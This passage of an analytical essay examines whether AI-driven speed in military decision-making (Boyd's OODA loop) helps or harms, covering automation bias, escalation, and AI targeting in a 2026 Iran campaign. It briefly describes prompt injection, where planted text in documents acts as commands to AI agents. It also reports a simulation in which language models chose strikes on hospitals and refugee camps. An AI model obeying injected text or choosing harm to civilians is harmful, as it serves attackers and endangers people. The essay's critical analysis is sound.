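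The half-beat is easy to identify in hindsight, but a theory of timing would have to predict when the opening will come, and Luft doesn't offer one. Speed also has a decent defense here, because a side that can act in seconds can wait for an opening and still use it, which a slow side can't. AI could watch for an opening continuously. But a commander would have to be willing to let it wait, and one who has to report cycle times to Hegseth has a reason not to. Rao, in *The Use and Misuse of the OODA Loop*, thinks that any dumb feedback process can go faster, and that the intelligent part is varying the tempo to suit the situation.

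### Speed in a crisis

If Blue's cycle in the earlier Red and Blue example is cut to 6 seconds and Red's stays at 10 minutes, Blue completes 100 cycles by the time Red makes its first considered reply. In a dogfight the extra cycles are useful, because Blue can watch Red's aircraft move the whole time. In a crisis between governments, Blue most needs to observe Red's decision, which comes once in 10 minutes. Until then Blue is reacting to its own earlier moves, to whatever Red's forces do automatically, and to guesses.

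If all this has confused Red, Blue has done well by Boyd's standards but may have failed to deter Red. Deterrence requires Red to understand what will happen if it acts and to have time to back down. It therefore depends on Red having a fairly accurate picture of events, whereas Boyd wanted to destroy the opponent's picture. A fast defense can still help to deter Red by making a surprise attack less likely to work, but this is the same as the missile-defense argument.

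Shinde retells a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, about what machines might add. Suppose the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 had carried autonomous weapons set to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the line. If Moscow had believed this, the blockade might have deterred it more strongly, because the choice between peace and war would have been Moscow's. Horowitz worries that Moscow might have taken the threat for a bluff. The threat would work because the weapon would fire automatically, and it would work just as well if the weapon took an hour to fire. Washington would still have needed time to convince the Soviets that the threat was real.

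Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, reaches a similar division of labor in *The Triage Trap* (*War on the Rocks*, 2026), though he never mentions Boyd's loop. He would let machines run at full speed against missiles and drone swarms, but he wants pauses built into deliberate or strategic strikes, where escalation, attribution and legality matter most. An officer would have to say in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now, and the strike would wait if the officer couldn't. Talbert concedes that such pauses take time and can turn into ritual.

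### The slower loop behind the fast one

States also compete over AI itself, and the decisive cycle in that competition may be the one in which they build and adopt it. Two Swedish officers, Erik Bengtsson and Kenny Grip, argue this in *Loopen bakom OODA* ("The loop behind OODA", Militär Debatt, 2026). This loop runs from a military need through development, integration, testing and security approval to use in the field, and then back to the developers. They compare it to logistics, which limits how fast an army can maneuver however quickly its commanders think. AI speeds up the writing of software, but if purchasing and security approval take as long as before, they become the bottleneck.

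Suppose Red learns to fool Blue's software within a month, and Blue takes a year to approve a fix. For most of that year Blue makes six-second decisions that Red knows how to exploit. Bengtsson and Grip point to Ukraine's drone units, which work closely with developers so that experience at the front quickly shapes the next version.

This is still a Boydian argument for speed, because what counts is adapting faster than the opponent. It supports Hegseth's push for faster software updates more than it supports faster decisions under fire. The officers add that frequent small updates need not mean more errors, though their evidence comes from civilian software.

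INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, takes the opposite view on decision speed, arguing that advantage shifts toward whoever can act coherently across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace "at computational speed". But acting coherently also takes more than speed, since faster processors won't join up the American services' separate network projects. Past wars give little reason to expect technology alone to decide the outcome. Richards cites Stephen Biddle's finding that since 1900 the side with the more advanced technology has won only about half the time.

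Richards also thinks that operating inside an opponent's loop suits contests that the opponents alone decide. But customers decide the outcome in business, and voters do in politics, and tricks that shock a rival may put customers and voters off. Competition over AI also involves many outsiders, including allies, investors and the companies that build the models. A government that confused everyone about its intentions might lose their help.

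### Adapting the loop for strategy

Boyd's ideas on strategy have distinguished defenders. Greenwood and Hoffman quote Colin Gray, one of the best-known modern strategic theorists, who called the loop a "grand theory" with "an elegant simplicity". Gray also gave Boyd an honorable mention among his favorite theorists, though an essay in The Strategy Bridge, *John Boyd's Revenge*, describes him as "no fan" of Boyd. Gray praised the loop's range and insight, which doesn't establish whether the faster side wins.

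Practitioners are divided too. For *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) asked 12 employees of a defense contractor, all with military backgrounds, whether the loop was a good metaphor for the Pentagon's planned joint command operations. Seven said yes and two said no, and one of those two preferred a network of links and nodes. Five of the 12 also indicated that they didn't know how the teams in those operations were structured, so this is weak evidence for either side.

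Boyd's best defense is his own 1987 remark that higher levels of command work at a slower rhythm, which answers Cavanaugh's charge that the loop always tells people to go faster. But that difference in rhythm creates a difficulty for AI. If software speeds up the lower levels a hundredfold and the cabinet still meets once a day, the cabinet can no longer steer the fight by reacting to events. In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026) wants commanders to steer before the fight, by deciding how confident a system must be before it acts and by setting automatic circuit-breakers.

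Greenwood and Hoffman go further and rewrite the loop for strategists, replacing its four parts with discovery, design, decision, and dissemination and monitoring. Discovery means actively searching for what drives and constrains the adversary, whereas a pilot would simply observe. Design means working out what the problem is and testing possible answers against each other. Decision includes an explicit judgment of risk, which they say Boyd left out. Dissemination and monitoring replace "act" because a high headquarters directs others to act and then has to find out whether the strategy is working.

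The two authors keep Boyd's ideas of feedback and relative tempo, but they say that strategy depends less on fast decisions than on understanding the right problem. One of their examples is the American plan for defeating Japan, which planners worked on for 35 years. Although they are among Boyd's warmest supporters, they agree with much of what his critics say about speed in strategy. They do not report testing their model against the ordinary loop.

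## The objection that machine speed multiplies errors

A planner who accepts Boyd's views on tempo, and applies his loop to armies as readily as to pilots, could still worry that a force that decides more often will make more mistakes. Part of this worry is arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a staff makes 10 decisions an hour and gets 5 percent of them wrong. With AI it makes 200 an hour and gets only 2 percent wrong, but its officers still have time to check only 10, even if they catch every mistake in those. Mistakes would rise from an average of one every two hours to four an hour, and 190 decisions an hour would go unchecked.

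| Per hour | Staff alone | Staff with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10 | 200 |
| Right decisions | 9.5 | 196 |
| Wrong decisions | 0.5 | 4 |
| Wrong decisions left after checking 10 | 0 | 3.8 |

Each decision is more reliable, but the staff makes eight times as many mistakes, and its officers miss nearly all of them. The staff also makes about 20 times as many right decisions. Before any checking, the software adds 186.5 right decisions and 3.5 wrong ones, or about 53 right decisions for every wrong one. That ratio is excellent against a swarm of drones, because every decision the staff fails to make leaves a drone unanswered. If the decisions are about bombing buildings in a city, the harm from one mistake may outweigh the good from 53 correct strikes.

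Software may not lower the error rate. In the July 2025 trial at Nellis, people and software made mistakes at roughly equal rates. At a 5 percent error rate, 10 of the 200 decisions would be wrong.

Critics also describe three ways speed could be worse than this arithmetic suggests. People short of time may defer to the machine, software may fail on unfamiliar or manipulated input, and fast systems on opposing sides may react to each other before anyone can intervene. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that objections to one kind of military AI often don't apply to another. That holds here, since a Phalanx gun in automatic mode has no operator to defer to it at the moment of firing, and a planning tool whose output waits for a commander's signature can't start an exchange of fire by itself.

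### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) lists trust in the system among the causes of friendly-fire losses to Patriot missiles in Iraq.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn published the main background experiment in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that people who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than people who knew a lot. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 earlier participants of similar age and education. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings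 and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, which might be wrong, and participants could change their answer.

In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The public did so in 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

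Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and they call this algorithm aversion. The figure probably exaggerates distrust. The 516 cadet trials are about the number the design would produce if every easy round with AI advice were counted. If so, many of the "rejections" came from cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

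Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but it means that a false assurance could mislead trained people more than untrained ones.

Results from the largest military sample weigh against automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Explanations of its advice reduced the distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluation. This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically obey software, but weaker evidence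 about how an officer would respond after reviewing a hundred targets in one shift, while a commander waits for a decision.

Senior American officers are wary too. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in fictional military AI systems with randomly varied features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. The heaviest civilian losses lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lightest. Whether China or Russia already had the technology made no clear difference.

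The October 2023 survey had nearly 100 usable responses. It measured officers' stated trust and did not test what they did with bad advice. *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's account for the Modern War Institute, adds a follow-up with nearly 500 officer cadets at civilian universities. The cadets were more willing than the senior officers to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

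None of these experiments isolates the effect of haste, which the objection depends on. The closest evidence comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists. Automation bias occurred in about 7 percent of cases, and the pathologists relied on the AI more when they were short of time. But AI help also seemed to reduce the loss of accuracy caused by time pressure, and the pathologists often resisted suggestions that contradicted their first opinion, whether or not the AI was right.

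Better software could make checking harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. In the worked example, an officer checking 10 AI decisions an hour would encounter a mistake about once every five hours, and few people stay alert that long when mistakes are so rare.

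### Unfamiliar and manipulated input

Software mistakes may also cluster, because every copy of a program tends to fail on the same kind of input. The AI-assisted staff in the example makes 200 mistakes in 50 hours. It might make four every hour, or it might make all 200 in a single hour, getting every decision wrong when the enemy tries something new. This sharp failure when conditions differ from those a system was built or trained for is called brittleness. An officer who checked 10 decisions in that hour would find 10 mistakes and easily notice the problem, but this only helps if the check comes before the action.

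An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. In 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan applied Boyd's loop to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Boyd's pilot could mostly trust his eyes and instruments, but an agent reads web pages, messages and documents that an attacker may have written. A language model has no reliable way to separate the information in them from instructions, so a planted sentence can work as a command. If some of the agent's information comes from an enemy, a faster loop means the agent carries out the enemy's plan sooner.

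Image recognition has a similar weakness. Feldman and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that small changes to a picture can make software misread it, and that an enemy can download public models and search for changes that have this effect. Adapting a public model to military use alters only part of it, so the same changes may still cause errors.

Careful testing would find some of these failures, but Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Hegseth's 30-day target for new models leaves too little time for it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 kept up the pressure to deploy within a month. It also made reliability one of its four pillars but assigned no office or funding to that work. Kane and Chaudhry add that untested systems may not save time, because operators who don't trust them will work around them.

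Language models may also choose badly when nobody has tampered with their input. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put three models in charge of countries in a simulated crisis for 30 runs each. On each of 14 turns, the models picked three actions from a list of 30 that included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one civilian target in about 67 percent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about 17 percent. Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian and dual-use targets rose from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

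Half of the listed actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The models are old, they had no military training, and no human players faced the same crisis for comparison. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a current system would do under an officer's supervision. The fourfold gap between models is more useful, since all three had the same list of actions. It suggests that an army's choice of model will affect how often it has to stop an unlawful plan.

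### Machines reacting to machines

White, of the US Army War College, thinks the loop is gradually losing its human decision. Software first merges observing and orienting into one step, recognition, as when an F-35 combines its sensor data into a single picture on the pilot's visor. Next it moves from recognizing events to anticipating them. In the last stage, which White calls "predict-act", it predicts one outcome with a confidence score and acts as soon as the score passes a preset threshold.

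Boyd wanted to act faster than the opponent could react, but a predict-act system strikes before the opponent has made the predicted move. It may also act without an explanation of why the move is coming, so a false signal can trigger a strike.

White's examples of predict-act systems already in service include Phalanx, the Aegis system on warships, Israel's Iron Dome and Ukrainian drones that steer themselves in the final seconds. Most of them predict where an object will be a few seconds from now, which is fairly easy to calculate from physics. Predicting that a government is about to attack is far harder, and success with missiles gives little reason to trust a machine to do it.

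White's main worry is that two such systems will trigger each other, and his precedent comes from the stock market. He blames competing high-speed trading programs for the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when roughly a trillion dollars of value disappeared within minutes. The two US market regulators that investigated the crash gave a more complicated account. A large investor's program had begun selling a huge quantity of futures without regard to price, and high-speed traders then passed the contracts rapidly among themselves. An automatic five-second pause at the futures exchange steadied prices, and most recovered that afternoon.

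The market comparison is both more hopeful and more frightening than White suggests. A five-second pause worked, so the remedy can be very short. But the exchange could stop buyers and sellers together, and nobody can do that to two armies. Exchanges also canceled some of the day's strangest trades, but military losses such as a sunken ship can't be reversed.

A small calculation, again with invented numbers, separates the effect of speed from the effect of the machines' response rule. Suppose each side answers every hostile move with one 20 percent stronger. The 13th answer is then more than ten times as strong as the first move. If each answer takes a day, leaders have 13 days to stop the exchange before it reaches that level. If each takes six seconds, they have 78 seconds. If each answer is instead 20 percent weaker than the move before it, the exchange dies out, and it does so sooner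 at machine speed. In this model the response rule determines whether the conflict grows, and speed determines how long people have to correct a bad rule.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the US research organization RAND, describes a wargame about a crisis in East Asia in which AI and autonomous systems were widespread. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows worse through actions that neither side meant as escalation.

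A wargame can show how sensible people might stumble into such a situation and expose an order or setting that nobody had thought through, but it can't show how likely the situation is. The designers choose the crisis and decide how the imaginary machines behave, the players have nothing at stake, and a handful of plays is too few to estimate a probability. To show that speed in particular was the cause, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times with fast and slow systems and compare the results.

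### Operation Epic Fury

The 2026 American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, shows how fast AI-assisted targeting has become. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude within the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 Iraq war. According to Pentagon data, the campaign totaled 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Kahn and colleagues, citing press reports, write that Maven brought information to senior commanders for decision in minutes rather than hours or days.

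A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but officers may have spent longer on each if several teams worked at once. If a proper review took 20 minutes, 14 teams working around the clock could have reviewed them all. The number of reviewers matters as much as the speed of the software, and armies may be tempted to use fewer reviewers. Before the war, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion that had needed more than 2,000.

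AI's role in finding and ranking targets is well documented, but its role in any particular mistake is much harder to establish. Military Times reported in March that a deadly strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, had raised concerns about the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. Central Command used Maven during the campaign, but that does not establish that the software contributed to the strike. Maven might have nominated the site, or officers might have approved it too quickly because the software was producing so many other targets. An old entry in a target database could have led to the strike with no AI involved. Until records are public showing where the target came from, what the reviewers saw and how long they had, the claim that the software was to blame is an allegation.

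In September, witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not guarantee control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The warning is consistent with the arithmetic of the worked example, but it describes a possible failure and doesn't explain what happened in Minab.

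The war in Gaza gives a reason to be careful about blaming errors on machine speed. Early reports said Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets from a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, giving officers more time to review targets would have changed little, because commanders had already set a permissive standard.

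### Slow decisions, human error and limits set in advance

Defenders of speed reply that slow decisions also kill people. Missile defense is the obvious case, but delay can also harm civilians. If a staff takes a day to approve a strike on a building, the soldiers inside may leave and a family may enter before the strike.

People also make terrible mistakes on their own or by overriding machines. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A fair test of AI compares its errors with those of real crews under pressure.

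AI could also give commanders more time to think. If software drafts a plan in one minute instead of 19, as in the September 2025 trial at Nellis, a commander could spend the other 18 questioning it. In the worked example, a staff that used the AI for only 10 decisions an hour would make 0.2 mistakes an hour instead of 0.5, and its officers could check every decision. It could make up to 25 decisions an hour before it made as many mistakes as it did without AI. This is a strong answer to the claim that AI must multiply errors, but it requires giving up most of the extra tempo.

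Setting limits in advance could preserve the tempo of machine decisions. Feldman and colleagues explain that before an American Aegis ship deploys, a board of its officers and senior enlisted sailors prepares packages of automatic behavior that the captain can activate. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes some newer weapons that let the operator define the kinds of target and the area, or "kill box".

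White wants commanders to set the confidence level near certainty in a murky crisis and lower in a fast defensive fight. He wants a system to stand by or defend by default when its confidence is low. He also wants teams that try to fool their own side's AI, and surprise audits in which a staff must reconstruct the reasoning behind a machine's plan by hand.

A 95 percent confidence threshold helps only if the system is right about 95 percent of the time when it reports that score, which may not hold in unfamiliar conditions. Successful deception is a worse problem because it produces wrong answers with high confidence scores, so White's default of standing by when the system is unsure doesn't help. His practice attacks would help more, but they can only reveal tricks that someone on his own side thinks of.

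Some judgments are also hard to write down beforehand. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, while a policy adviser considers whether it should. The policy adviser's answer may depend on an ally's mood that week, or on whether local people will keep providing intelligence. Summers accepts that Western armies can't keep their current form of oversight at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments must stay with people.

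Limits set in advance therefore work better for missile defense than for choosing targets in a city. In a city, a commander could cap AI-nominated strikes at the number the staff can properly review, and hire more reviewers to raise the cap.
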